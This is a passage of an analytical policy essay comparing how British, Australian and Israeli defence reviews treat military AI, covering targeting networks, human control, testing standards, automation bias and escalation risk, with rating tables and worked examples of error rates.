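The £1bn figure comes from the defence secretary's foreword, not the reviewers' chapters. According to the UK Government's *Strategic Defence Review oral statement*, he repeated it in Parliament and promised to double investment in autonomous systems by the next election. *The Strategic Defence Review 2025 two pager* (2025), a summary from HRFCA, an association that supports reservists and cadets, gives "up to £1bn" instead, so readers of the two documents could not tell whether the figure was a minimum or a maximum.

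Each service would use the web differently. The army's Project ASGARD combines AI, intelligence and long-range weapons to find and strike enemy forces at greater distances. The navy would use AI to detect Russian submarines in the North Atlantic, and the air force has NEXUS, a cloud-based command system that uses AI. For land warfare, the reviewers thought a "20-40-40" mix was likely to be necessary, with 20 per cent crewed vehicles, 40 per cent reusable systems such as surveillance drones, and 40 per cent single-use weapons such as shells and attack drones.

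The Strategic Defence Review also described forecasts of the arrival of artificial general intelligence as "uncertain but shortening". The term means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks without help. The review said this technology would have profound implications for defence but did not specify them.

### Testing, trust and human control

The reviewers came closest to discussing the reliability of AI in their chapter on the air force. They wanted crewed fighters to remain central to British air combat until AI and autonomy had reached "the necessary levels of capability and trust". The condition is sensible, but they did not say who would judge whether AI had met it, or how. They also did not apply it to the targeting web, which would handle far more targets than a fighter squadron and arrive much sooner than a new generation of jets.

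Their recommendations on test and evaluation are mostly about saving time. They wanted companies to have easier access to military test sites, and NATO countries to recognise one another's test results where the testing was "well-founded". Mutual recognition works for a truck or a radio, but a target-recognition program would still need to be tested again for new terrain.

Two other proposals could help or harm testing, depending on how officials carry them out. One was a regulatory "sandbox", an area of sea where the navy and companies could test new technology under more flexible rules. Failures there would do less damage than failures in a busy shipping lane, and engineers could learn from them. The other was to cut the burden that defence standards and contract conditions place on industry by at least half. Many standards probably should go, but the reviewers did not say which ones protect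 soldiers or civilians and should stay.

The 2025 Strategic Defence Review called for the ministry to evaluate the new armed forces every year on equipment availability, how long they could keep fighting, how quickly they put technology to use, how many experiments led to adoption, how well they worked with NATO, and how fast they made decisions. The list does not include accuracy, so a targeting program that proposed targets faster each year could improve several of these scores even if it proposed the wrong vehicles.

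The reviewers gave more attention to failures of computer networks. They described the ministry's cyber risk as intolerable, wanted the ministry to retire old systems, and set a deadline of July 2026 for a report on whether critical data flows were dependable. Better data would also make the AI in the targeting web more reliable, but it would not show whether the software had learned to recognise the right things.

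The reviewers did not discuss human control of weapons. Early in the review they wrote of "military systems making decisions at machine-speed", but in the passage on ASGARD they promised only machine-speed "decision support". A program that decides by itself needs quite different safeguards from one that advises an officer. The reviewers did not explain which they meant, or whether a "decider" in the targeting web had to be a person. Their only mention of ethical standards was a prediction that Britain's competitors would probably not follow them.

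As in the United States, existing policy may help to explain these gaps. In November 2024, seven months before the review appeared, the ministry published *Dependable AI in Defence*, which sets out who is accountable for military AI and how officials should manage its risks. The review also had to cover submarines, housing and medical care, so it could reasonably leave the details to that document. But it discussed cadet forces and schemes to help soldiers buy homes, so it also had room for a sentence saying that the faster adoption the reviewers wanted remained subject to this policy.

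### Escalation

The reviewers discussed escalation often, and mainly as something for Britain to manage. They wanted NATO to have a full range of nuclear and conventional options, so that it would not have to respond to an attack with either too little force or far too much. More long-range conventional missiles would provide some of the options in between. They also wanted Britain to keep "escalation dominance", by which they meant the ability to detect an attack, identify the attacker, choose when and how to respond, and escalate again if necessary.

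The Strategic Defence Review never linked escalation to AI. The nearest it came was a general warning that technology "creates new paths for escalation", citing cyberspace and space as examples. It made a similar point about cheap commercial weapons. It also recommended that senior officials use wargames to learn about escalation risks, and that the armed forces keep lines of communication open with China to avoid miscalculation and inadvertent escalation. Both measures would be useful in a crisis that AI had made worse, but the review did not require the wargames to include AI.

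The omission matters because the targeting web could weaken crisis stability. The reviewers described British combat aircraft as able to destroy threats before an enemy launches them, and a faster network would help the aircraft find those threats. In peacetime that may deter an attack, as the reviewers expected, but in a crisis it could give an enemy a reason to fire first.

The reviewers repeated the existing rule that only the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, which rules out launch by a machine. They did not discuss whether AI might supply the warnings a prime minister would act on.

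### The Lords inquiry and the government's reply

The Lords committee started work in January 2023 at the suggestion of Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). Its main message, which gave its report its title, was to proceed with caution. It found that the government had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" with military AI, and made 36 conclusions and recommendations, according to the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*.

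Rishi Sunak's Conservative government replied in February 2024. The main exchanges, from the UK Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), were these:

| What the peers wanted | What the government answered |
|---|---|
| Official definitions of fully and partially autonomous weapons | Refused |
| Human control at every stage, particularly when a weapon selects and attacks targets | Agreed, but the form of control would depend on the context |
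| Testing standards, and thresholds for a new legal review when a weapon's behaviour changes | Trials and legal reviews were already part of its controls; a material change would justify a new review, but it set no threshold |
| Training that enables operators to override a weapon | Agreed, and was considering licences and regular recertification |
| No use of autonomous weapons that could raise the risk of unintended escalation | Recognised the danger and pointed to research and consultations |
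| A leading British role in banning AI from nuclear command, control and communications | Promised human political control of nuclear weapons, without endorsing a ban |
| Swift agreement on international rules for autonomous weapons | Existing law was enough, but Britain would keep taking part in talks |
| Annual figures for spending on defence AI | Hard to separate from other costs; it was looking for ways to give a better picture |
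| Enough time and information for Parliament to scrutinise AI policy | Promised suitable information, but no set time for debate |
| Minutes, membership and yearly reports from the ministry's AI ethics panel | Would publish the minutes and membership; was considering regular reports |

The government said it rejected the definitions because it feared that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning such weapons, and that a ban might then cover systems whose autonomous functions the armed forces had switched off. This is a fair worry about treaty negotiations, but it does not explain why the ministry could not use a working definition for its own purposes, such as deciding which weapons need the most demanding trials.

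The government and the peers agreed more on the wording of human control than on its substance. The government counted every point in a system's life at which qualified people "influence, direct or limit" its behaviour, whereas the peers had singled out the moment of selecting and attacking a target. For example, if engineers restrict a naval drone to certain kinds of ship and a commander then confines it to one stretch of sea for six hours, people have limited it twice, though nobody approves the individual attack. The government replied that a battle at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than a crowded city would. That is persuasive when a missile is ten seconds from a ship and a person could not approve each shot in time. But without a minimum level of human control for each setting, officials could respond to an accident by pointing to almost any earlier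 decision as the human control.

The committee's recommendation to ban AI in nuclear command, control and communications went further than the pledge that the American AI commission had proposed in 2021, which covered only the decision to launch. The ban would also affect some of the systems that carry information to leaders. The British government promised human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", wording that leaves room for AI everywhere except in the final decision. Lord Lisvane, the committee's chair, accepted in an interview with Army Technology that intelligence gathered with AI might inform political and military decisions. He was concerned about handing the decisions themselves to AI, because of the risk of escalation.

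The government's best offers were on openness and training. It admitted it had "more to do" on the ethics panel, which had met six times without publishing any minutes. It promised *Dependable AI in Defence* "shortly", but the policy took another nine months. The 2025 reviewers worked for a new Labour government and had no duty to take up any of this. In their account of the process, they praised the work of parliamentary committees, giving as examples the work on readiness for war and on Ukraine, but not the Lords inquiry on AI.

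### The reviewers' case for speed

Robertson, Barrons and Hill appeared before the Commons Defence Committee on 11 June 2025, nine days after the review came out. The review set out a nine- or ten-year programme, and Barrons thought it would leave Britain in a reasonable position if Russia posed no direct military threat before the 2030s. If the threat came by 2030, he thought the government should carry out the same programme faster. He noted that the head of German intelligence expected Russia to test NATO in 2029.

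Robertson was proud of the review's attack on risk aversion, which he said an internal review would never have contained. Barrons said he meant aversion to risk "particularly over money". As in the American strategy commission's report, the complaint was mostly about slow procurement. In their chapter on people, however, the reviewers also objected to a trend towards "safety at all costs" in military training, arguing that soldiers who take no risks in training will take them in battle. The reviewers did not apply this argument to AI, but it also supports tough trials there, since a program that has not been tested against decoys in exercises will face them for the first time in war.

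Fred Thomas, an MP, asked how anyone would know whether the army had become ten times more lethal, as the reviewers wanted. Barrons answered that ten years from now an infantry company of about 100 people should be able to destroy ten times as much of the enemy in a given time. He called this "more an attitude and an approach to technology" than an equation, and added that people would know it when they saw it.

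A hypothetical example shows what the ambition would require of the software. If a unit attacks 20 targets a day and 5 per cent are mistakes, it makes one mistake a day. At 200 targets and the same error rate it makes ten, and the rate would have to fall to 0.5 per cent to get back to one. If an officer takes three minutes to check each target, daily checking time rises from one hour to ten. The unit must then find many more officers or have its existing officers check less carefully, which is how automation bias develops. More powerful weapons could reduce the problem by destroying more with each strike, but AI that proposes targets faster makes it worse unless it also becomes more accurate.

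Robertson also told the committee that every recommendation had a timeline. Some do not, as Lincoln Jopp, another MP, had noticed. The AI investment fund, for example, has no date.

### Critics who wanted more speed

Most of the MPs' questions at that hearing concerned money and delivery. Tanmanjeet Singh Dhesi, the committee's chair, suggested that the review was already out of date because NATO was moving towards a spending target of 5 per cent of national income, while the reviewers had planned for 2.5 per cent rising to 3. Jesse Norman asked how Britain could greatly speed up its investment in drones. In a January 2025 report on AI capacity and expertise in British defence, the committee had similarly urged the ministry to make AI a core part of its work and match its ambitions with action.

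Dhesi also read out criticism from Keith Dear, one of the review's listed expert panellists. Dear thought that separating the review from the government's spending decisions had "neutered it", because the hard choices would come later and out of sight. Robertson dismissed such objections as nit-picking.

Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, also doubted that the ministry would deliver, though they broadly share the reviewers' aims. In *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action*, they observed that most of the targets concern new institutions and processes, and that faster procurement would need the kind of cultural change that defence has consistently struggled to make. The same criticism applies equally to safety, since a ministry that cannot change how it buys may not manage to change how it tests.

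Some members of the House of Lords thought their own committee was too careful. In the April 2024 debate on its report, Viscount Waverley said that "proceed with caution" was "for an ideal world" and that, with war on the horizon, it was time to move on from the abstract and procedural (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). His objection has some force against the committee's wish for definitions, but much less against training operators or repeating a review after a software update, which armed forces need most when a war is close.

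### Critics who wanted more safeguards

Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against armed drones, complained that the Lords committee's members came entirely from the country's political and military establishment. Its *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) called the committee's conclusions "hardly radical" but accepted that many of the recommendations were useful. The committee's membership may make its report more persuasive, because it is hard to attribute the conclusion that the ministry has not kept its promises on AI to hostility towards the military when it comes from people with long careers close to the armed forces.

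These objections date from before the 2025 review. Among critics of the review itself, cyber security specialists came closest to asking about reliability. A guest commentary for RUSI found the review "somewhat light on details" about operations in cyberspace, on which the targeting web depends. *The UK Strategic Defence Review (SDR), cyber and British warfare*, published by Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, describes a "conceptual black hole" at the strategic level but welcomes the targeting web as a practical step forward. An enemy who broke into such a network could feed it false targets, so cyber defence is part of making AI reliable, but it does not address the mistakes that software makes without enemy interference.

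### Ratings

| Risk | Strategic Defence Review, 2025 | Lords committee, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI fails or misidentifies targets | Named | Assigned |
| Operators trust AI too much | Absent | Binding |
| AI escalates a conventional conflict | Absent | Assigned |
| A machine launches nuclear weapons | Absent | Assigned |

The review is rated "named" for its remark about trust in autonomous aircraft. Its "absent" rating on nuclear launch matters least, since the prime minister's sole authority already covers that risk. The Lords committee is rated "binding" on operators because it wanted them trained before they used the weapon, including in when to override it. That rating is a little generous, as the peers were writing about autonomous weapons, not software that only advises. Their nuclear proposal is rated lower than the American AI commission's because they asked Britain to lead international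 efforts towards a ban but attached no date or condition to Britain's own systems.

### Delivery by late 2026

The government had promised a Defence Investment Plan, which would allocate money to the review's proposals, by autumn 2025, but it missed this first major deadline. Barrons had told MPs that the plan would decide the review's fate, and that if it did not follow the review's direction, an "alternative programming exercise" inside the ministry would have neutered the whole effort. UK Defence Innovation, by contrast, began work in July 2025, ahead of the reviewers' deadline.

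By December 2026 the deadlines for the uncrewed systems centre, the Digital Warfighter group and the report on data flows had all passed. It was too early to judge the targeting web, the most important of the AI proposals, because its first usable version was due by the end of the month and the complete network in 2027. The reviewers wanted quarterly progress reports on the digital platform to go to the defence secretary, not to Parliament. But they also recommended a law requiring the ministry to publish some figures each year, including equipment availability and programme schedules. MPs could learn from those figures whether the targeting web was late, but not how often it picked the wrong target.

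## Australia: the Defence Strategic Review of 2023 and the strategies that followed

Stephen Smith and Sir Angus Houston, who finished Australia's Defence Strategic Review in February 2023, hardly wrote about AI. Britain's reviewers had written a good deal about it, though very little about whether to trust it. The public version of the Australian review contains the phrase "artificial intelligence" once, in a sentence about technology that Australia would develop under AUKUS, its security partnership with Britain and the United States. The word "autonomous" appears twice, both times in the pages on the air force.

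### What the reviewers asked for

AUKUS has two pillars, nuclear-powered submarines and advanced technology. Smith and Houston gave AI as one example of the technology, along with hypersonic weapons and systems for tracking activity at sea. They wanted selected technologies developed "in the shortest possible time" and a senior official to work only on this.

The only autonomous system the Defence Strategic Review named was the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, a drone that Boeing developed with the Australian defence department to fly alongside crewed aircraft. The drone would be cheap enough to lose in combat, and the Review called for Australia to develop it further with the United States. The Review did not discuss which decisions the drone would make by itself.

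Smith and Houston were writing a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but their pages on the army mention neither AI nor drones. Within days of the review's public release, the army's chief, Lieutenant General Stuart, nevertheless promised to use more robotics, autonomous systems and AI (Australian Department of Defence, 2023).

Australian planners had long assumed that they would have ten years' warning of a major attack. The government abandoned that assumption in 2020, and the reviewers, Smith and Houston, thought that long-range missiles had since removed much of the protection that distance used to give. They had much less time than the 12 to 18 months that comparable reviews had usually taken, and wrote that the shorter timetable had helped them.

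The Defence Strategic Review also urged faster procurement. It said officials tinkered with designs in a "quest for perfectionism" and that their risk management was "misguidedly risk-averse". It advised the department to buy ready-made equipment where possible, change it as little as possible, and bring a "minimum viable capability" into service quickly. Senior officers would define that minimum at the start, and the government would approve it.

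For software, a minimum viable capability could include a maximum error rate, so the review could naturally have mentioned testing here. Smith and Houston asked only that "sceptical and trusted advisers" examine any proposal to change a design after purchase, because such changes cause delay. That makes sense for a truck, but an official who took the advice literally would also resist retraining a ship-recognition program on the ferries and fishing boats of Southeast Asia.

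The 2023 Defence Strategic Review expresses more concern about escalation than about AI. It says that Australia must regard the risk of nuclear escalation as real, and that the country's best protection is the American nuclear guarantee and new efforts at arms control. It also lists a growing risk of miscalculation in the region alongside the rapid conversion of new technology into weapons, but does not consider whether one might cause the other.

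### Did the review miss AI?

Critics at the time complained that the review had largely missed AI. The review does mention AI only briefly, but Smith and Houston asked for much of what military AI needs. They wanted faster investment in targeting systems and intelligence processing, as well as networks that connect sensors to weapons and keep working under cyberattack. Janes (2023), the defence publisher, described the review as a call for more work on disruptive technologies for command, communications and surveillance.

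The stronger criticism is therefore a narrower one, that the public version of the review calls for fast targeting systems but leaves out the software that would increasingly run them and the mistakes that software makes. The longer, classified version may have covered both, but members of parliament and companies have to work from the public one.

The reviewers wanted the new Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator, which pays companies and universities to turn inventions into military equipment, to be an "unencumbered entity" outside the defence department. The government set it up, but in 2025 it moved into the group led by the Vice Chief of the Defence Force so that military needs would guide its spending directly.

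### Where the money for AI is

Smith and Houston also recommended replacing occasional white papers with a National Defence Strategy every two years. The defence department writes these strategies itself and has published two, in 2024 and 2026, each with an investment programme.

AI is hard to find in either programme. Aina Turillazzi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces*, traced it through the 2024 programme, which planned A$330 billion of investment over ten years, and found that the department paid for AI mostly through the budgets for networks, data and command systems. The most concrete item was A$8.5 billion to A$11 billion for data and information technology, which supports OneDefence, a project to merge the department's scattered data. Two other projects use AI but don't have "AI" in their names. The navy's Bluebottle, a small uncrewed boat, uses neural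 networks to process sensor signals on board, and the air force's new battle management system uses machine learning to help units stay coordinated when an enemy interferes with radar and communications.

The Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Integrated Investment Program* (2026) raised the ten-year total to about A$425 billion and divided it into 14 categories, none of them AI. A separate factsheet from the Australian Department of Defence (2026) lists A$12 billion to A$15 billion for autonomous and uncrewed systems, about 3 per cent of the programme, and notes that this money is already included in other categories. Nuclear-powered submarines and their infrastructure get A$71 billion to A$96 billion.

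Even the figure for uncrewed systems does not measure spending on AI, because it includes drones that a person steers from the ground and leaves out software that helps officers choose targets. The department plans to spend A$7.5 billion to A$10 billion on its targeting organisation and related command systems, partly to process data and prioritise targets faster, but does not state how much will go to AI.

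There are practical reasons to spread the money this way, since software that finds submarines is of little use without sonar and a network. But it also means that nobody outside the department can work out how much it spends on AI, or compare that with what it spends on checking the results. Test and evaluation is funded from lines called "future investments", which also cover research, experiments and minor projects. These lines total roughly A$19 billion to A$26 billion across the programme's chapters, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that is for testing.

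### The systems on order

The department has become much more specific about hardware since 2023.

| System | What it does | Status in the 2026 programme |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost Shark | Very large uncrewed submarine for surveillance, strike and logistics | A$1.7bn contract signed in 2025 |
| Speartooth | Smaller uncrewed submarine for similar tasks at shorter range | Part of a A$4.8bn–5.8bn budget for undersea warfare and uncrewed vessels |
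| Bluebottle | Surveillance boat powered by sun, wind and waves | Fleet to grow to 55 |
| MQ-28A Ghost Bat | Drone that flies with crewed aircraft | A$1.4bn commitment in December 2025 to make it fully operational |
| Large Optionally Crewed Surface Vessels | Six warships with up to 32 missile cells each | Construction from the mid-2030s |
| Army uncrewed systems | Surveillance, targeting and supply | A$1.5bn–2bn; deliveries began in March 2026 |

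The chapter on air operations puts spending on uncrewed air systems at A$6.1 billion to A$8.1 billion over the decade, but a panel in the same chapter gives about A$4.3 billion.

"Autonomous" covers very different degrees of independence here. A Bluebottle that chooses its own course between two points raises few questions about the use of force, but Ghost Shark raises more because the department lists strike among its tasks without stating whether a person must approve each attack. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so it would be hard for a person to approve an attack while the vessel is submerged. The accelerator is paying three Australian companies more than A$6 million in total to demonstrate ways to communicate with and control autonomous systems under water, which suggests the department knows the problem is unsolved.

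Officials have also become more willing to describe AI as changing war. The Australian Department of Defence's *2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026) factsheet lists advances in AI and autonomous systems among the features of a more dangerous world, alongside coercion and competition between states. Officials mainly respond by adopting the same technology faster. AI is one of six priorities for military innovation, and the investment programme promises "embracing greater risk" in bringing new technologies into service. Smith and Houston had called for this attitude to risk in general, and the department now applies it to a list that includes AI.

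### Legal review, human control and testing

On paper, three safeguards offset this appetite for risk. One is the department's promise of a legal review of every new weapon before use, under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The law forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so reviewers need evidence of how often an autonomous weapon picks the wrong target.

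Australia's governance rules for AI in defence and security, as Turillazzi summarises them, also require lawful use and human accountability before a system enters operations. In July 2024 the department opened a Defence AI Centre to coordinate responsible adoption. Turillazzi considers the arrangement a work in progress that lags behind the forces' adoption of AI.

None of this settles how much testing is enough. The Australian Department of Defence's investment programme does not specify what evidence a legal reviewer must have, what error rate is acceptable or whether a software update requires a new review, a question the House of Lords committee put to the British government. Article 36 covers weapons, so a program that only recommends targets may not be reviewed at all.

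The department cites as a success a December 2025 trial at the Woomera range in South Australia, in which a Ghost Bat hit an airborne target with a missile. That was a real achievement, but one success is weak evidence of reliability. If a system works with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p* to the power *n*. For *p* = 0.9, that chance first falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 29, so testers would need 29 successes without a failure to state, with 95 per cent confidence, that the system works at least nine times in ten. Those trials would cover only the conditions they were held in, and testers might have to repeat them after an update. Simulation can supply many cheaper trials, if it is realistic. The department plans to build test ranges for the Ghost Bat, which suggests that it expects to run more trials, but it gives no numerical standard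 that the drone has to meet.

The department gives an example of human control instead of a rule. In 2025 the AUKUS partners put AI models into robotic systems that carried out surveillance and simulated strikes, "all with a human in the loop". Keeping a person in the loop is easy during an exercise, when no enemy is jamming the link and a slow decision does no harm.

### Turillazzi's account of how a crisis could get worse

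Turillazzi, a doctoral researcher at the Australian National University, wrote her April 2026 brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group in Seoul that works to reduce nuclear danger. She thinks military AI could help prevent mistaken attacks by improving the tracking of ships and aircraft. It could also keep forces reliably supplied, which could reassure commanders who would otherwise act early for fear of being cut off. But she sees three ways in which Australia's plans could make a crisis worse.

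Faster decisions could lead to inadvertent escalation. Australia's battle management system and its planned network of undersea sensors both shorten the time between detecting something and deciding how to respond. In a crisis over Taiwan, signs of missile activity could set off alerts across allied networks before anyone had a complete picture, and diplomats might not keep up.

The second danger is automation bias. Turillazzi points to an Australian project called Intelligent Automated Decision Superiority, which filters and ranks intelligence so that officers can act on it sooner. An operator under pressure might trust the system and accept a false alarm as a real threat. She calls the result accidental escalation, though a commander who raises the alert after a false alarm does so intentionally and is mistaken only about the facts. She contrasts this with the case of Stanislav Petrov,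 the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

The third pathway she identifies depends on what rivals believe. A Chinese naval commander who notices Australian and allied forces tracking submarines cannot easily tell whether they are looking for ordinary submarines or those that carry China's nuclear missiles. If he fears for the missiles, he may act early to protect them. Australia's latest plans make this worry more concrete. According to the department, the AUKUS partners already use shared AI to process data from each country's sonobuoys, the floating sensors that aircraft drop to listen for submarines.

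This last argument is the most specific to Australia and, I think, the most persuasive of the three, because it does not depend on any machine going wrong. Better AI would alarm the Chinese commander more. The argument from speed is less certain, because software that analyses a warning faster can also give leaders more time to think about it, if they use the minutes saved that way.

Her evidence is mostly work by other researchers, including RAND and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and the stated purposes of Australian projects. She describes no exercise or incident in which an Australian system misled its operators, though such evidence may not exist yet because many of the projects are years from completion. She also writes that Article 36 requires informed human judgement in attacks, but it requires only a legal review, in which the reviewers decide how much human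 judgement the law requires.

### Her remedies

Turillazzi's main proposal is "decision advantage with brakes". Software for intelligence, planning or targeting would have a slow mode for crises, in which it would need stronger evidence before issuing an alert and would have to display its uncertainty. It would also record which version of the model produced each important output and on what assumptions, and teams would regularly attack the system to find its faults. A slow mode could do harm if the missiles were real, and she does not specify who would switch it on. But it addresses a danger that neither Smith and Houston nor the department dealt with.

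She would also forbid higher-risk uses of AI until the OneDefence project met set standards for data. This is the closest proposal in the Australian debate to a condition for fielding AI. The rule would catch errors that arise when two units work from inconsistent records, but it would not replace trials, because a program can still misread a standardised image.

To reassure rivals, she wants the government to publish a short list of what it will not automate. Other governments could not verify the list, a weakness it shares with the pledge on nuclear launches that the American AI commission proposed. However, Australia would give up almost nothing by publishing it.

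Her final remedy is faster purchasing, so she partly agrees with the 2023 reviewers. She argues that late delivery tempts the forces to rush a system into use or rely on a prototype. She adds that the department needs its own technical experts, because otherwise nobody can check the records that her first proposal would produce. Some of the evidence for this came from Smith and Houston, who found contractors managing other contractors through several layers of a project, with too few public servants to supervise them.

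### Too little AI, or too few safeguards?

Other critics of the 2026 strategy worry that Australia is moving too slowly. Modern Diplomacy's *Australia's Defence Strategy Looks to the Past While Future Threats Go Unanswered* (2026) argues that the government recognises the importance of AI and autonomous systems but underfunds them. The Perth USAsia Centre's *The 2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026) welcomes the increased funding for uncrewed systems, but notes that nuclear-powered submarines, which will not enter service until the 2030s, will dominate spending.

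Analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, were also fairly positive. In The Strategist's *NDS 2026* (2026), Mike Hughes called the new strategy "an evolution, not a revolution", and a companion article on cyber security noted that the government now explicitly treats AI as a core enabler.

The complaint about underfunding is hard to test because the government publishes no total for AI. The figure for uncrewed systems is small beside that for submarines, but software also costs much less, so a small budget might be adequate. The two camps also disagree less than they seem to. Turillazzi says the task is not to slow adoption, and her remedies would not stop the government from spending more. Their positions would conflict when a brigade wanted a system that had not yet met the data standards.

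Officials have responded more fully to calls for speed than to calls for safeguards. The Australian Department of Defence's *2026 National Defence Strategy and Integrated Investment Program* (2026) promises record investment and "greater speed to capability". In August 2026 Richard Marles, the defence minister, published a ten-year innovation strategy focused on rapid adoption of AI and quantum computing, according to Information Age's *Australia unveils high tech defence roadmap* (2026). In response to concerns about safeguards, the department cites the legal reviews and its statement about a human in the loop.

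### Ratings

| Risk | Defence Strategic Review, 2023 | Integrated Investment Program, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI fails or misidentifies targets | Absent | Assigned |
| Operators trust AI too much | Absent | Absent |
| AI escalates a conventional conflict | Absent | Absent |

Australia has no nuclear weapons, so the table leaves out the risk that a machine launches them. The 2026 ratings apply to the programme's chapters on weapons, targeting and command. The "assigned" rating reflects the legal review, which gives lawyers a chance to stop a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers. The review must come before use, which could justify "binding", but it tests whether a weapon is lawful and sets no standard of reliability.

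An investment programme lists planned purchases and explains them, so few people would look there for a theory of escalation. Smith and Houston had a broader task, and their review covered climate change, fuel storage and the recruitment of cyber specialists. But they pressed for only one autonomous aircraft by name, and some of their advice remains secret. Their silence on escalation is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than that of the American strategy commission a year later, which recommended AI for faster decisions and published its report in full.

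## Israel, Norway and Sweden: AI in budget and long-term defence commissions

Israel's commission on the defence budget had more direct access to evidence about military AI than any other body compared here, because the Israeli army was using AI to help choose targets in Gaza while the commission met. In press coverage of its report and in the longest expert critique, AI appears only as something to spend more on, if it appears at all. Norway and Sweden, which were at peace, asked their commissions to look further ahead and gave them more time.

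### The Nagel defence commission

Jacob Nagel, a reserve brigadier general and former acting national security adviser, chaired the commission and delivered its report to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in January 2025, after the allotted four months. The report has 110 public pages and 20 classified ones, according to Globes' *Nagel C'ttee calls for higher defense budget, avoids financing issue*.

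The commission recommended adding NIS 133 billion (about $40 billion) to the defence budget over ten years. The supplement would be NIS 9 billion in 2025, NIS 15 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, and smaller amounts after that. At least NIS 80 billion of the total was for force build-up, meaning new weapons, units and stockpiles. The supplement came on top of money the army had secured before and during the war. Researchers at INSS put the whole increase at about NIS 275 billion, although the three sums they list add up to about 255 billion. By their account, the average annual budget would rise from NIS 67.3 billion to NIS 96.6 billion.

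Most of the public argument was about these totals. The defence establishment had at one point asked for an extra NIS 220 billion over four years, while the finance ministry thought NIS 10 billion a year was enough. Nagel gave the army less than its minimum and declined to say which taxes or cuts should pay for it. The finance ministry wanted a smaller sum and the army a larger one, so neither had much reason to ask how well particular systems worked.

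The Jerusalem Post reported that Nagel wanted Israel to invest much more in space, cyber warfare, AI and technology in general. Arutz Sheva, an Israeli news site, listed the commission's main principles, among them that Israel's security should always rest on superior quality, including superior technology, and that wars are mostly decided while a country builds its forces. The second principle is a good argument for testing AI early, with trials of a targeting program included in the ten-year plan alongside its purchase. Neither the newspapers nor INSS's researchers report that the commission drew this conclusion.

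Nagel was more forthcoming in an interview for Technion UK's *The “Nagel Committee Report”* (2025). He described work at the Technion, Israel's main technical university, on AI for decision-making and for mapping and detecting tunnels. He said that during the war researchers had quickly turned academic ideas into battlefield systems, including drone swarms. He offered this as proof of good cooperation between universities and the army, but gave no figures on the systems' performance. He heads the Technion institute that connects researchers with the armed forces, so he had a professional interest in more defence research and was unusually well placed to ask for the results.

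The Israeli commission's mandate was to look forward, so it did not cover the most instructive case, the failure of 7 October 2023. That morning Hamas used cheap drones to knock out cameras and remotely operated guns that the army had come to rely on along the Gaza border. Little of that equipment was AI in the sense used here, but a commission that had studied the attack would have had to consider how far an army can depend on machines that an enemy is trying to disable.

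The commissioners could perhaps have pointed to another body, the defence ministry's new administration for AI and autonomy. The ministry set it up five days before they reported, to lead research, development and force build-up in these fields for all the armed services, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration* (2025). The administration may test AI well, but it is not an independent judge of its own products because its job is to advance AI.

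### Striking first on a warning

The Nagel commission discussed escalation at length and mostly favoured it. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel Must Bolster Military, Panel Warns* (2025) reported that the commissioners rejected the pre-war hope that deterrence would secure long periods of quiet. They wanted Israel to be ready to strike pre-emptively, when an attack seems imminent, and preventively, to destroy a capability that an enemy might use later. They ranked preventing an enemy's build-up above "extended quiet" and wanted responses to be "as disproportionate as possible". Nagel proposed devoting 70 per cent of the effort to attack and 30 per cent to defence.

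This kind of escalation is deliberate. The commissioners wanted enemies to expect it, and the October 2023 attack gave them a reason, because Hamas had used the preceding quiet years to prepare. But that expectation weakens crisis stability, since an enemy who thinks Israel will strike first may fire before it does.

The doctrine also makes a false warning more dangerous, including one from an AI system. Let *p* be the probability that a neighbour is about to attack, *M* the harm if Israel waits and the attack comes, and *F* the harm of striking a neighbour who had no such plan. If a strike would stop the attack completely, striking does less harm on average when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or when *p* is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). Leaders who think an unnecessary strike half as bad as a missed attack should then strike when *p* is above one third. Leaders who put much more weight on prevention,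 and think an unnecessary strike a tenth as bad, should strike when *p* is above about 9 per cent.

If a warning program is right 95 per cent of the time, and one troop movement in a hundred is a real preparation for an attack, only about one alarm in six will be genuine, as with the software that flagged tanks on a mostly civilian road. The first group of leaders would wait for more evidence, while the second would attack, and in about five cases out of six they would hit a neighbour who was not planning to attack.

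Intelligence officers would not normally rely on one program, and a second independent source could make it a good deal more likely that a warning is correct. But a commission that recommends striking first has more reason than most to ask how often warnings are wrong. In the published accounts, nobody on the commission asked this about AI.

### What INSS's researchers criticised

INSS researchers based their analysis on the unclassified report and private conversations with several members. Besides the short timetable, they criticised three things that are more relevant to AI than they noted.

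The researchers complained that the commission had settled professional disputes before the army had finished investigating the war. One was whether the army's basic fighting formation should be the division or the brigade, which officers had debated for two decades. The commission chose the division, but the researchers thought the fighting in Gaza supported the brigade. If the evidence was too incomplete to settle that dispute, it was also too incomplete to judge AI, yet the commission recommended spending much more on the technology before anyone had published an account of AI's mistakes.

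They also looked for the commission's view on how many of Israel's aircraft should have pilots, and found one remark. The commission thought Israel would probably need two or three more fighter squadrons between 2035 and 2040, depending partly on "the scale of the unmanned aerial force". INSS's researchers estimated that these squadrons could take between a quarter and more than 40 per cent of a decade of American military aid. Spending on that scale depends on a forecast of what drones will be able to do by 2040. Britain's reviewers had at least given a condition, though a vague one, when they said crewed fighters should remain central until people could trust autonomous ones.

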